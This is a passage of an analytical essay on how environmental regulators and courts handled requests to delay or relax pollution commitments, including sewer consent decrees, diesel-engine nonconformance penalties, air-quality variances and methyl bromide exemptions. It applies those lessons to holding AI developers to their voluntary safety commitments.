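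Cleveland's sewer district looks like a clearer case of changing a decree's schedule and method while raising its standard. The original decree called for a plant that could treat 400 million gallons a day with the help of chemicals. Under a proposed change that the EPA announced, the district would build a smaller plant and take other measures, including expanding five of its six deep tunnels. It would have to cut overflows by more than the original decree required, with until the end of 2034 to finish the extra reductions. It would also have to finish its last tunnel a year earlier than previously required.

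The proposed changes to Cincinnati's decree were mostly minor. According to the Department of Justice's *Notice of Lodging of Proposed Modification to Consent Decree* (2023), two projects would move later in the order of work, a few designs would change, and the city and county would gain a process for dealing with previously unidentified overflow points. Other decrees end because the city complies. The EPA reported in 2026 that the 1999 decree in Port Clinton, a small Ohio city on Lake Erie, had ended for this reason after 27 years.

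In these cases, dates and methods were changed far more readily than standards. The cases are examples, not a count, and most come from one state. The court's file also wouldn't show that a city had asked its regulator for a lower standard and been refused privately. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from how the test works, because a later date or a cheaper design addresses a problem with money, while a lower standard gives up part of what the government settled for.

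It also helps that these decrees set measurable requirements. Anyone with a flow meter or a good model can check whether a new design still gets Akron to zero untreated overflows. Larch's 100-hour test would allow the same kind of check, whichever method Larch chose. The companies' promises to the White House couldn't be checked this way, because they set no level of protection.

### Who pays, and when

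Cities argue that they deserve more flexibility than a company would, because their residents pay the bill. Dan Horrigan, then mayor of Akron, said in 2023 that the $209 million treatment plant the U.S. EPA wanted would require a 20% rise in sewer rates, according to Ideastream Public Media's *U.S. EPA says Akron must build a $209M water treatment plant* (2023). "I cannot justify this expense to our residents," he said. He said the plant would run at most three times a year and that the city would already be treating 99% of its wet-weather flow without it. His successor, Malik, compared the benefit to inches on a football field. Smaller systems make the same argument about deadlines. A sewer district in Jefferson County, Ohio, under state deadlines rather than a federal decree, asked in August 2026 for more time on three small treatment plants and called the extension "essential" to its long-term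 finances, according to the Herald Star's *Jefferson County asks Ohio EPA to extend wastewater plant deadlines* (2026).

This argument has some merit, because the last few overflows are often the most expensive to remove and poor households cannot switch to a cheaper sewer provider. That also limits the comparison with AI developers, since no rival could take Akron's customers while it upgrades its sewers.

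But Judge Adams did not accept that Akron's residents faced an unusual burden. He found that their combined water and sewer bills were comparable to those in other Ohio cities and would remain so even with increases to pay for the plant. Under the rates that the council approved in October 2025, by 11 votes to 1, the average sewer bill will reach $68.65 a month by 2029, and the plant would add a noticeable $15. The October increase was the first retail increase in ten years, and the proposal included a 40% discount for households below a set income. A discount protects poor customers without putting sewage in the river. Lowering the standard would also save them money, but the city has a duty to the people affected by the overflows too, and Akron itself noted in court papers that they have high rates of asthma and heart disease, low incomes and a history of underinvestment.

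Affordability is therefore a better argument for a longer schedule than for a lower standard, because time lets a city spread the cost. But during a delay, sewage keeps overflowing and the work can become more expensive. While Akron was fighting its plant, the estimate rose from $209 million to $265 million, an increase of $56 million, which is what the city had once said the entire plant would cost.

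Youngstown's agreed change to its consent decree left open how the city would pay for the work. When the government asked the judge in September 2025 to approve the smaller plant, it noted that the city had discussed raising sewer rates by 5% a year for four years. By November 2026 the city administration wanted 14% a year for five years, which would nearly double the rates, to pay for $404 million of federally required work. The city council refused and told the administration to do more to cut costs, according to The Vindicator's *Youngstown officials reject sewer rate hikes, pay raises* (2026). Charles Shasho, the deputy director of public works, then held back the contract for the first phase of a major wastewater project, according to The Vindicator's *Contract for wastewater project on hold* (2026). The court can hold the city to the earlier deadline it accepted in exchange for a smaller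 plant, but the council still has to vote for the money.

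## When competitors have already complied: the diesel engine decrees

Truck-engine makers, unlike Akron, can lose customers to rivals. In 1998 several of them signed nearly identical consent decrees with the same deadline. Two later asked a court for more time, after others had spent heavily to meet the deadline, so the judge had to consider how a delay would affect the companies that were complying.

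### The bargain

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and harmful airborne particles. By 1998, a new truck engine in the United States could emit at most 4 grams of nitrogen oxides per horsepower-hour of work. The EPA alleged that the leading makers had programmed their engines to pass the laboratory test but to change the timing of fuel injection on the highway. This saved fuel but raised emissions to two to three times the limit. According to GAO's *Air Pollution* (2004), seven makers sold 1.3 million such engines between 1987 and 1998, and these emitted about 15.7 million tons more nitrogen oxides than the rules allowed. The makers argued that the rules had not clearly prohibited what they did.

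The EPA could have refused to certify the engines, which would have stopped the assembly lines at once. Instead it settled with Caterpillar, Cummins, Detroit Diesel, Mack, Volvo and others, which together paid $83.4 million in fines. The five named companies could keep selling their existing engines until 1 October 2002. From that date, all their new engines had to meet a limit of 2.5 grams, which other makers did not have to meet until January 2004. Because both changes fell on the same date, each company had to redesign its engines only once. The government wanted the early date to make up for some of the past pollution, and expected it to prevent 1.2 million tons over 25 years, less than a tenth of the excess.

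In the EPA's copy of the Caterpillar decree, the company states that, on the best information it had, this schedule was the fastest it could technically manage. The two sides also agreed that "unanticipated or increased costs" would not excuse a delay. But a company that missed the date could keep selling engines by paying a nonconformance penalty on each one, using credits earned by cutting emissions elsewhere, or matching late sales of old engines with early sales of clean ones.

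### Cummins says it will be ready

The five makers at first all planned to use cooled exhaust gas recirculation, which sends some of the exhaust back through the engine. In January 2001 the EPA warned them that their designs might switch off too much of the pollution control to prevent overheating and condensation. By then Caterpillar, Detroit Diesel and several other makers were asking the agency to postpone the deadline.

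Judge Henry Kennedy (2002) recounts in *United States v. Caterpillar, Inc.* that Caterpillar dropped exhaust recirculation in March 2001 for its own technology, ACERT. On 17 April Cummins announced that it would meet the deadline with recirculation, and Mack soon said the same. Seven weeks after Cummins's announcement, the EPA told all the makers that it would not move the date. Kennedy does not say that Cummins's announcement caused the refusal, but it must have made refusing easier, because the agency no longer had to wonder whether anyone could meet the deadline.

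Caterpillar did not expect to have ACERT ready until the third quarter of 2003. A spokesman told the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, "We have bet the farm," and said the company was very confident the technology would work (*Caterpillar Still Talking To EPA*, 2001).

Detroit Diesel formally disputed the deadline in February 2002 and Caterpillar did so in March. The EPA certified Cummins's first engines on 1 April and one of Mack's in July. When the dispute reached Kennedy's court, Cummins filed a brief against its two competitors, saying that it had invested a great deal of time and money and that a delay for the others would put it at a severe disadvantage.

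### Three estimates of the cost

Caterpillar and Detroit Diesel argued that the cost had risen sharply. When they signed the decrees, the EPA had estimated $300 to $800 an engine. In January 2002, the agency estimated that meeting the same limit would cost $8,943. The companies' own estimate was $14,189, because they expected the new engines to burn more fuel and need more maintenance than the EPA expected.

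The EPA replied that its two figures measured different things. The 1997 figure was the cost of taking an engine that actually emitted 4 grams down to 2.5. The second, used to set nonconformance penalties, started from the engines companies were selling, which emitted about 6 grams on the highway. It therefore included the cost of removing the software that had let them exceed the old limit. Extra fuel over the engine's life, for example, accounted for $3,620 of the $8,943, while the 1997 estimate had assumed no lasting fuel cost. The EPA said the cost of going from 4 grams to 2.5 alone had risen by 22%.

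Kennedy accepted this, and on the main point he was probably right. But the EPA had also underestimated some costs. Its *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (2002), the rule that set the final penalties, gave two further reasons for the gap. The newer figure covered only the first year of production, when costs are highest, and included expenses nobody had raised earlier, such as redesigning trucks to fit bigger engines. The EPA also cut its average from about $8,940 to $6,810 after further talks with the manufacturers.

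An AI developer that blames the cost of a safeguard could inflate its figure in the same way. If Larch has neglected its security for years, part of what it spends to meet a new security promise is the cost of catching up.

### Why the judge refused

Kennedy applied the test for changing a decree that Judge Adams would later apply to Akron, and turned both companies down on 5 September 2002. He found that they had not proved that their costs had risen as much as they claimed, or that the increase was unforeseen. He based the second finding partly on the clause on increased costs, as Adams later did. He also pointed to the penalties, since the most obvious reason to need them was that complying had turned out to be too expensive.

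The companies also complained that they had too little time left to test their new engines. Kennedy replied that they had been given four years. He added that after the EPA refused to move the deadline, they had kept investing in the old engines, which were selling unusually well because truck fleets wanted to buy before the deadline.

The companies based their public-interest argument on that rush. They predicted that fleets would stock up on old engines and then buy few new ones, which would eliminate half to two-thirds of the expected cut in pollution. The EPA recalculated using many of the companies' assumptions, though not their forecast of the rush, and still found a reduction of just over 1 million tons. The companies offered to refit engines already on the road to make up for a delay. Kennedy was not persuaded that this would offset all the extra pollution, and he added that a party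 cannot escape a decree just by proposing an attractive alternative.

Finally, he reasoned that a delay would deprive the makers that had developed compliant engines of the "level playing field" that the decrees had guaranteed. This harm to Cummins and Mack probably did not decide the case, because he had already found that the companies failed the test. But it was relevant to his ruling, because the parties to the Caterpillar decree had agreed that a court settling any dispute should consider the effect on the other settling makers.

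AI developers could copy that clause. Those that signed the Seoul commitments made similar promises at the same time, but they did not agree to consider how relaxing one company's safeguards would affect the others. When a developer's framework mentions competitors, it usually does so in an escape clause. If the engine makers' decrees had included such a clause, Caterpillar's lateness could have released Cummins from its promise.

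### How a nonconformance penalty works

Congress created these penalties in 1977 to solve a problem with demanding standards. If a standard requires new technology, one maker may fall behind and be forced out of the market. A regulator that wants to avoid this may be tempted to weaken or delay the standard for everyone. A penalty lets the late company keep selling while the standard stays in force. The EPA sets one in the following steps:

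1. It decides whether to offer a penalty at all. The standard must have become harder to meet, meeting it must take substantial work, and at least one maker must be likely to fall behind for technical reasons.
2. It sets an upper limit on emissions. For the heaviest engines in 2002 this was 6 grams, roughly what existing engines emitted on the highway. Under the general rule, a company cannot pay to sell an engine that exceeds the limit.
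3. It estimates what complying costs per engine, including the buyer's extra fuel and maintenance. For the heaviest engines, the average was $6,810 and the 90th percentile was $12,210.
4. It turns these costs into a scale that rises with emissions. In the first year, a heavy engine emitting 3 grams would incur a penalty of $3,640, one emitting 3.5 grams $6,946, and one at the 6-gram limit $12,210.
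5. The maker pays for each engine, and the money goes to the Treasury.
6. The penalty rises every year, so waiting becomes steadily less attractive.

The top of the penalty scale is well above the average cost of complying, because a penalty equal to the average would leave any company with unusually high costs worse off for having complied. To set the scale, the EPA needed confidential cost figures from the engine makers, and these were rough. Their estimates of warranty costs differed by more than a factor of ten.

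### A two-company example

Suppose that two engine makers, Alder and Birch, each sell 10,000 engines a year and earn $10,000 on each one before spending on emissions. Complying costs $6,000 an engine. If one company's costs per engine are lower, it cuts its price by half the difference and takes 1,000 sales a year from the other for every $1,000 difference in cost. The table gives yearly profits.

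| Penalty per engine | Both comply | Only Alder complies | Neither complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million each | Alder $16 million, Birch $112 million | $100 million each |
| $2,000 | $40 million each | Alder $24 million, Birch $84 million | $80 million each |
| $6,000 | $40 million each | $40 million each | $40 million each |

With no penalty, Birch makes an extra $72 million by ignoring the standard while Alder meets it. Birch sells 16,000 engines at a profit of $7,000 each, while Alder sells 4,000 at a profit of $4,000 each. Alder expects this, so it does not comply either, and the public breathes dirtier air.

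With a $2,000 penalty, Birch still makes more than twice as much by paying as it would by complying, and Alder's best response is still to pay as well. The government collects $40 million a year, and the engines are as dirty as before.

At a $6,000 penalty, Birch earns the same whether it complies or holds out. Alder also earns the same whatever Birch does, so it can invest in a clean engine without guessing what its rival will do. The yearly increase in the penalty gives Birch a reason to comply. If the penalty rises to $7,000 and Birch still holds out, its profit falls to $30 million even if Alder keeps its price the same.

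In the first row of the example, Alder earns $16 million after switching to clean engines while its rival has permission to wait. A postponement without a penalty would have put Cummins in a similar position. A company treated like that would have good reason to wait, too, the next time a regulator set a deadline.

But the example assumes that buyers like both engines equally. Suppose 1,000 buyers a year choose Birch's old engine over Alder's new one because they trust it. Alder then earns $36 million and Birch $44 million, even with a $6,000 penalty. The EPA asked for comments on this problem in 2002. Two companies agreed it was a concern, and one proposed adding lost profits to the penalty. The agency decided it did not have the data to quantify it.

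### After the deadline

Caterpillar paid penalties on the "bridge" engines it sold from October 2002, which had lower emissions than its old engines but missed the new limit (Equipment World, *Caterpillar to record $37 million in emission expenses in 2003*, 2003). This cost $17 million in 2002 and was expected to cost $37 million in 2003 (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2003). These were modest sums for a company that earned $798 million in 2002, and in July of that year Caterpillar had told investors that the size of the penalty would have a "relatively immaterial" effect in 2002.

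Kennedy had written that the penalties were for a maker that had tried everything and still could not comply, and that Congress did not intend them as a cheaper alternative. In practice, Caterpillar could choose to pay them, because its decree counted payment as compliance. It switched to ACERT knowing that the new engines would miss the deadline.

In October 2002 Caterpillar also told a federal appeals court that it would challenge the EPA's approval of Cummins's engines, claiming they contained illegal devices of the kind that had led to the decrees. Cummins said the controls in question operated less than 3% of the time, at high altitudes and in extreme temperatures. A lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told reporters that Caterpillar should instead get its cleaner engines on the road, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Caterpillar Asks Court For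 Intervention In Dispute With Cummins* (2002).

By January 2004 Caterpillar was describing itself as the only maker with a full line of engines certified to the 2004 standard. It had therefore kept its promise late without lowering the standard, but the public had breathed the extra pollution in the meantime. The penalty for that pollution went to the Treasury and, to some extent, protected rivals from unfair competition.

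The penalty system did not fully protect the makers that complied early. GAO found that four of the makers that had to build cleaner engines early lost a combined 23% of the market between 1998 and September 2003. Their customers went to one maker that had until 2004 to comply, and to two that faced the early deadline but had paid penalties or offset their emissions in other ways. GAO noted that other factors contributed, and the penalty system cannot have caused the whole loss because the comparison begins four years before the deadline. Still, engine makers and truck companies told GAO that the new engines were at a disadvantage beside the old ones, an effect the EPA had been unable to price.

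Buyers were wary mainly because they had not had time to test the new engines. GAO contacted ten large trucking companies, chosen for their size rather than at random. Only two had bought many trucks with the new engines by the deadline, and those trucks ran well but used more fuel. Four others had each bought between 840 and 5,000 extra trucks with old engines. The makers hired workers to meet the extra demand and laid off many of them when orders dropped.

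The decrees prohibited the makers from stockpiling engines to evade the new limit. ENR reported in *EPA Is Probing Whether Manufacturers Undercut Clean Engine Sales* that the EPA asked them for marketing records in 2002 to find out whether they had encouraged the early buying. A Cummins spokesman said the company had "no reason to encourage a pre-buy", since it already had a compliant engine (FleetOwner quoted the remark from a newspaper).

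The early buying also reduced the environmental gain. The EPA had expected the decrees to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about 4 million tons, 1 million from the early deadline and 3 million from adjusting the software in older engines when owners had them overhauled. GAO concluded that the decrees had cut pollution, but later and by less than the EPA expected, because fleets bought more of the old engines before the deadline, bought fewer trucks after it and went longer between overhauls. As the companies had argued, the rush reduced the benefit, but Kennedy was right that the decrees would still do a lot of good.

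### Navistar and the penalty for one company

The next big test was a 2001 EPA rule that required the whole industry to cut nitrogen oxides from heavy diesel engines by 95%, to 0.20 grams, by 2010. Most makers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on selective catalytic reduction, which uses a chemical to turn nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. Navistar, one of the seven makers that had settled in 1998, tried to meet the limit with a form of exhaust recirculation and failed. It stayed legal by using emission credits it had saved, but in October 2011 it told the EPA they would run out during 2012.

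On 31 January 2012 the EPA issued an interim rule that let makers sell engines emitting up to 0.50 grams, two and a half times the standard, if they paid a penalty of $1,919 per engine. The agency skipped the usual notice and comment period, arguing that Navistar might otherwise be unable to sell a full range of engines. The rule was plainly meant for Navistar, though any maker could in theory use the penalty.

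Mack, Volvo and other compliant makers sued. They objected to the lack of notice and argued that the penalty was too low and the emission limit too high. Navistar argued that they had no right to bring the case. Judge Brown's opinion for the appeals court in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (June 2012) held that they did, because they competed directly with Navistar and Congress had created these penalties partly to protect makers that comply.

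The court then struck down the rule. An agency may skip public notice in an emergency, but only Navistar's profits were at risk, and Brown endorsed the rivals' description of the rule as an attempt "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices". She did not rule on whether the $1,919 penalty was too low. It may have been, since the EPA admitted that it had not based the amount on the factors used in earlier rules. If it was too low, the other makers were in Alder's position in the second row of the table. A spokesman for Mack and Volvo told Transport Topics that the companies had always wanted a level playing field (*Court Voids Interim Engine Rule That Allows Navistar's Sales*).

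Three months later, after taking public comments, the EPA issued a final rule with higher penalties, as the D.C. Circuit (2013) noted in a related case. The rivals challenged this rule too, and the court struck it down in December 2013 because the EPA had not given adequate notice of a change to its definition of "substantial work", one of the conditions for offering a penalty. By then Navistar's circumstances had changed, and the EPA's lawyer said that cancelling the rule would do no harm, according to Justia's *Daimler Trucks North America LLC, et al. v. EPA* (2013).

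The compliant makers won both cases, but one of the two penalties was in force for most of 2012 and 2013. Suing was still worthwhile, because the first case removed the $1,919 penalty within five months and its replacement was higher. An AI developer that has paid for its safeguards has no similar remedy under the Seoul commitments if a competitor drops the same promise, though it can complain publicly or drop its own promise.

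## Variances and exemptions: official permission to fall short

The engine maker Navistar was able to pay a penalty instead of meeting a standard that its rivals had met. Authorities also excuse companies, free of charge or for a small fee, when they accept that a company cannot comply yet. Whether such permission stays rare and temporary depends largely on who grants it and what the applicant has to prove.

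### Variances, modifications and unenforced rules

Suppose a rule lets each factory in a region release 10 kilograms of solvent a day, and one factory will release 15 until its new filter arrives in March. If the authority grants a variance, that factory may release 15 kilograms a day until March, while the limit for the others stays at 10. A modification would instead replace the limit, as when a court approves new terms for a consent decree.

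The regulator could also know about the extra solvent and do nothing, but the factory would still be breaking the rule, and a new inspector could fine it the next day. Nobody would have set an end date or written down a reason. According to *About Variances*, a guide from South Coast AQMD, the air pollution agency for the Los Angeles region, a variance is the only legal way for a company to keep operating without penalties while it fixes a violation. The agency's inspectors and engineers cannot grant one.

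The table compares five kinds of official relief.

| Relief | Who decides | How long it lasts | Is cost a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance from the 1977 water pollution limits | The EPA, or a state with its approval | The plant gets its own limit | Only if the plant's costs are far outside the range the EPA considered |
| South Coast air variance | An independent board of five | Usually a year or less | Yes, if the company could not have avoided the hardship |
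| Steel extension of 1981 | The EPA, the Justice Department and a federal court | Until the end of 1985 at the latest | Yes, if the company spends the money on modernising its mills |
| Critical-use exemption for methyl bromide | The countries in the ozone treaty | One year at a time | Yes, if users have no affordable substitute |
| Presidential exemption from air-toxics rules | The President | Up to two years, renewable | No, the technology must be unavailable |

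### When a company cannot afford to comply

In 1972 Congress told the EPA to limit industrial water pollution in two stages. The EPA based the first limits, which plants had to meet by 1977, on the average of the best existing plants in each industry. Stricter limits would follow in the 1980s. Coal and quarrying companies argued that the EPA had to excuse a plant that could not pay to meet the first limits. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument without dissent in *Environmental Protection Agency v. National Crushed Stone Association* (1980).

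The EPA granted variances only to plants that were "fundamentally different" from those it had studied when it set the limits. Unusually high costs could count as a difference, but a lack of money could not. Suppose the EPA had found that cleaning up wastewater would cost quarries between $1 million and $3 million. A profitable quarry that needed $12 million of equipment because of difficult terrain might get a variance, but a struggling quarry that needed $2 million would not, even if it had to close. A variance could also tighten the limit if a plant's differences made pollution easier to control.

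Justice White reasoned that the EPA had already weighed the industry's costs against the benefit of cleaner water, so excusing a plant because its owner was poor would undo that judgment without any new information about either. He also pointed out that Congress had expected closures. An official report had estimated that the first limits would shut 200 to 300 plants. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, one senator had warned that economic variances become "a tool used by powerful political interests" and that exceptions can become the rule. Congress instead offered small businesses cheap loans. It also let the EPA investigate, with a public hearing, any company's claim that the rules were forcing it to close, but this power did not allow the EPA to relax the limit.

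For the second stage, the law did take account of what a company could afford. The company had to have already met the first limits, use the best technology within its means, and keep making progress. An AI developer could similarly commit to a minimum that it will not relax for lack of money, with some leeway on the measures beyond it.

Congress was more generous to the steel industry in 1981. American mills were losing ground to foreign producers, and they had to modernise while also paying for pollution equipment due by the end of 1982. A government, industry and union committee had estimated that they would be short of $1.7 billion to $2 billion a year. Under the Steel Industry Compliance Extension Act, the EPA could give a company until the end of 1985, but only if it found that:

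1. the company needed the delay to pay for modernisation;
2. it would spend the postponed money on its mills by July 1983;
3. it would accept a court decree covering every plant that was in violation;
4. it had enough money to comply by the end of 1985;
5. it was obeying its existing decrees, apart from negligible violations;
6. the delay would not make the air worse.

The head of U.S. Steel had told the Senate that the industry would spend an extra $500 million to $700 million on modernisation. According to GAO's *The Steel Industry Compliance Extension Act Brought About Some Modernization* (1984), ten companies applied for extensions and proposed to spend $828 million, but only five received them, and those five committed $49 million.

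The fifth condition was a major obstacle because nine of the ten applicants had outstanding violations. The EPA wanted to judge each company's record as a whole, but the Justice Department insisted that each violation be negligible on its own. Four companies, with $587 million of the proposed spending, failed the condition, though the EPA thought three of them would have failed even its looser test. The approved companies also cut their planned spending, and U.S. Steel reduced its plan from $195 million to less than $14 million.

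The Act did less than hoped to modernise mills, but it limited relief well, because a company that had broken its last promise could not easily get more time by making another. The EPA also won concessions in return for the delays. Some companies, in a hurry for approval, accepted controls on plants that no decree had covered, and U.S. Steel agreed to share a new process for controlling blast furnace emissions with its competitors free of charge. The process cost about $1 million per installation, against about $6 million for older methods, and two other companies expected it to save them a combined $9.8 million.

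Regulators could similarly ask an AI developer that wants more time to finish a safeguard to share what it has learned with other developers. U.S. Steel's rivals benefited from its extension, whereas Cummins and Mack would have lost customers if Caterpillar had won a free delay.

The Act did not by itself loosen any existing decree. In 1983 a federal court in Pennsylvania held that the Act had not changed the terms of an earlier U.S. Steel decree, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *United States v. U.S. Steel Corp* (1983).

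### Sworn evidence and emailed requests

In California's 35 air districts, hearing boards decide whether to grant variances. Kenneth Manaster, a law professor who chaired the San Francisco Bay Area's board for eleven years, describes them in *Fairness in the Air*. Each board has a lawyer, an engineer, a medical professional and two members of the public. The district's governing board appoints the members, but they act independently of it, according to South Coast AQMD. In the South Coast district, the company seeking the variance and the district's lawyers call witnesses, who testify under oath and face questions from the other side. The public may also testify, and the board deliberates in the open.

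To get a variance, a company must show that it is breaking a rule, or soon will, for reasons beyond its reasonable control. It must also show that complying immediately would close a lawful business or amount to an unreasonable taking of its property, without a matching benefit in cleaner air, and that it has considered cutting production instead of seeking a variance. While the variance lasts, the company must reduce its excess emissions as far as feasible, and measure and report them if the district asks.

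In practice, boards grant variances for serious hardship short of closure. In 1999 the Bay Area board granted one to a candy company that would otherwise have lost about $27.8 million in sales. But the company must not have caused the hardship itself. The same board refused a packing company in 1996 because it had failed to buy a pollution control kit before the deadline. Some companies have argued that the board should consider only whether they can comply today, but boards have rejected this. Manaster compares such a company to a runner who joins a marathon near the finish line.

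A variance also has limits that the board cannot waive. It cannot allow a public nuisance or excuse a company that built polluting equipment without a permit. The California Health & Safety Code's *Section 42358* (2019) limits a variance to one year unless it includes a schedule of steps towards a final compliance date. In the South Coast district, the company pays a fee based on its extra pollution. The state's Air Resources Board can revoke or change any variance that does not meet the law.

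Boards across California granted 657 variances in the year to June 1981, 410 of them in the South Coast district. In 2002 they granted about 660. South Coast AQMD's *Hearing Board Report* (2014) lists 17 requests decided in December 2013. The board granted 15, denied one and dismissed one. The denied and dismissed requests both came from a utility that could not test a broken generating unit on time. The board granted the utility's third request at the end of the month. The district's staff opposed none of the 17.

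The high approval rate doesn't necessarily mean that the board would agree to anything. Eight of the 15 variances involved no extra pollution, because the companies mostly needed time to repair monitors or carry out tests. Companies with weak cases may also not have applied. One month of decisions is too little to judge how strict the board was, but when the staff almost never object, the process depends heavily on the board's own questions.

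Other officials have sometimes considered the hearing board too lenient. In 1989 the board let a refuse-burning power plant in the city of Commerce keep running while it tried to meet emission standards. The district's staff asked for a new hearing, and the Air Resources Board's staff said the plant had not met the legal test, the Los Angeles Times reported in *AQMD Tries Again to Cut Plant's Emissions*. The hearing board upheld its decision, the Los Angeles Times reported. In 1991, after wider controversy over the hearing board's practices and membership, the legislature replaced all its members and required its lawyer, engineer and doctor to have more specialised experience.

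Companies had a much easier task when they asked President Trump for relief from rules on toxic air pollution in 2025. The Clean Air Act lets a president exempt a facility for up to two years if the technology to comply is not available and the exemption serves national security. In March 2025 the EPA invited facilities covered by nine recent rules to email their requests before the end of the month, while it reconsidered the rules. The EPA said in its *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* that a request did not entitle a facility to an exemption and that the President would decide on the merits.

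Trump was the first president to use this power. In 2025 he signed seven proclamations that exempted more than 180 facilities in 38 states and Puerto Rico, according to The Standing's online tracker, *Trump exempts 180+ facilities from Clean Air Act air-toxics rules* (2025). The Environmental Defense Fund, which opposes the exemptions, counts more than 500 facilities that could have applied, so roughly a third got relief within a year. The tracker, since updated, also reports a May 2026 ProPublica investigation, which found that the application was not rigorous and that the EPA's air quality experts played no meaningful part.

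The government did not give reasons for each exemption either when the EPA listed 47 facilities that the President had exempted from a rule on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants, according to the American Public Power Association. Those facilities have until July 2029 to comply, two years after the original deadline, and must meet the older requirements in the meantime. Some may have had good grounds, but outsiders cannot check whether the technology was really unavailable at a particular plant. The President may also extend or renew the exemptions, and if the EPA weakens the rule before they end, the plants may never have to meet the stricter requirements.

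### Acid rain: no variances and low costs

Congress gave power plants no such hearing in its 1990 acid rain law. The law required plants burning fossil fuels to halve their sulphur dioxide emissions in two phases, the first from 1995 to 1999, according to Denny Ellerman's *Lessons from Phase 2 Compliance with the U.S. Acid Rain Program*. The government issued a limited number of allowances, each good for one ton of sulphur dioxide. Plants could buy and sell them, and each plant needed enough to cover its emissions for the year.

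Equipment in the chimneys measured emissions continuously. According to EPA's *Acid Rain Program SO2 Allowances Fact Sheet*, a plant without enough allowances to cover its emissions owed a penalty and also had to offset the excess, usually by losing allowances. It could not ask a board to excuse it on the grounds that compliance was expensive.

Suppose a plant emits 10,400 tons but holds only 10,000 allowances. The law set the penalty at $2,000 a ton in 1990 dollars, so the plant would owe $800,000 and still have to make up the missing 400 allowances. If allowances were selling for $150, it could have bought them in time for $60,000. At those prices, any sensible manager would buy the allowances, and compliance has been close to 100%.

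Allowance prices were low partly because of luck. The EPA reported that allowances cost much less than projected in the programme's early years, and that market observers credited new technology and cheap low-sulphur coal, including coal from Wyoming. The programme therefore did not face the strain that Akron and Caterpillar did. If allowances had cost nearly as much as the penalty, utilities would have pressed Congress for relief, and we cannot tell from the record of compliance how Congress would have responded.

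The design of trading also reduced the need for variances, because a plant with unusually high costs could pay another plant to cut more. AI developers could not easily copy this, because the danger from each model is separate. If one company protects its weights better than it promised, a thief can still steal another company's weights.

### Why some relief shrank and some spread

The clearest case of shrinking relief is methyl bromide, a pesticide that growers use to clear soil of pests before planting. It damages the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the layer, required industrialised countries to stop producing it for most purposes by 2005. They could still ask for "critical-use" exemptions. In the United States the process had several steps:

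1. Growers and other users applied to the EPA.
2. The government reviewed the applications and nominated some to the other countries in the treaty.
3. A technical committee under the treaty assessed each nomination. The UNEP handbook drafted for this purpose put the burden on the nominating country to supply enough information.
4. The treaty countries decided how much each country could use and for what.
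5. The EPA issued a rule that allowed production of that amount.

An application round could take up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, and the exemption covered a single year. Growers who wanted to keep using methyl bromide therefore had to start the next application before the previous exemption had taken effect. The exemptions were also narrow. UNEP's *Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide for 2005* allowed Belgium 0.18 tonnes for chicory, for example.

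The exemptions were nevertheless large at first. Down To Earth (2004) reported that the countries agreed on more than 12,500 tonnes for 2005 in March 2004, then in November added to that amount and agreed on more than 11,700 tonnes for 2006. The argument was that growers had no economically viable substitute. The United States received 6,898 tonnes of the 2006 total, more than all the other countries combined, according to UNEP's *Critical use exemptions* (2004). By 2016 its allowance had fallen to about 235 tonnes. A UNEP list of the countries' decisions still includes exemptions for 2025, twenty years after the ban. The totals exclude methyl bromide used for quarantine, which has a separate exemption.

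Better substitutes must explain much of this fall, but the procedure also mattered because it turned each improvement into a smaller allowance. A grower who had no alternative in 2004 had to show the next year that there was still none, and independent experts checked the claim. Under an open-ended exemption, the grower would have had little reason to look for a substitute, and nobody would have had to check again whether one existed.

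An end date alone did less. California's variances expire too, yet boards granted about as many in 2002 as in 1981, because equipment keeps breaking and districts keep adopting new rules. Expiry stopped individual companies from staying exempt indefinitely but did not reduce the number of new applicants. The presidential exemptions also expire, but the President can renew them without having to get an outside expert to review the evidence. The Act did not allow the steel extensions to go past 1985. GAO's audit came out more than a year before that date, so it does not show whether the five companies met it.

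The permitted reason for relief matters as much as the end date. Congress refused to accept expense as a reason to excuse plants from the first water limits, because almost any company can say that a rule is expensive. Few can show that their plant is fundamentally different from the rest of the industry.

A developer that relaxes its own safety framework is ruling on its own request for an exemption. Larch, the developer in the earlier examples, could instead agree in advance to take such requests to an outside panel. If its filters stopped testers for 20 hours in May instead of the promised 100, the panel would ask when Larch started work on them and how many people it assigned. A shortfall that Larch could have avoided would not qualify for an exemption. The panel would not accept the competitor's new model as a reason, since every developer has competitors.

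If the panel accepted Larch's case, it might let the company release the model to a small group of vetted customers until 1 October and require monthly reports on attempted misuse. The standard would still be lower for those months, but the public would know by how much, for whom and until when. On 1 October Larch would have to pass the 100-hour test, withdraw the model or make its case again with new evidence.

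## Pledges with no outside enforcer: industry programmes and climate targets

Companies that sign an industry code of conduct or set their own climate targets don't have to persuade anyone before they relax those promises. A California factory that wants relief from an air pollution rule, by contrast, has to persuade a hearing board. Most of these voluntary promises did badly once they became expensive to keep, though a few did well.

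### The chemical industry's code of conduct

During the 1980s Americans lost trust in chemical companies, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one company from another, so one firm's accident hurt the reputation of them all. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

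The code contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. Members had to reduce waste and emissions continually, but by no set amount, so a scheme to save office paper could have satisfied the requirement. Each company graded its own progress once a year. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had expelled nobody by the late 1990s.

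Cutting emissions cost each company money, while the whole industry shared the better reputation, so every member had a reason to leave the work to others. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members did so by comparing them with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They combined size data for 3,606 plants with the toxic releases those plants reported to a federal register. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of rubbing alcohol. Then they predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

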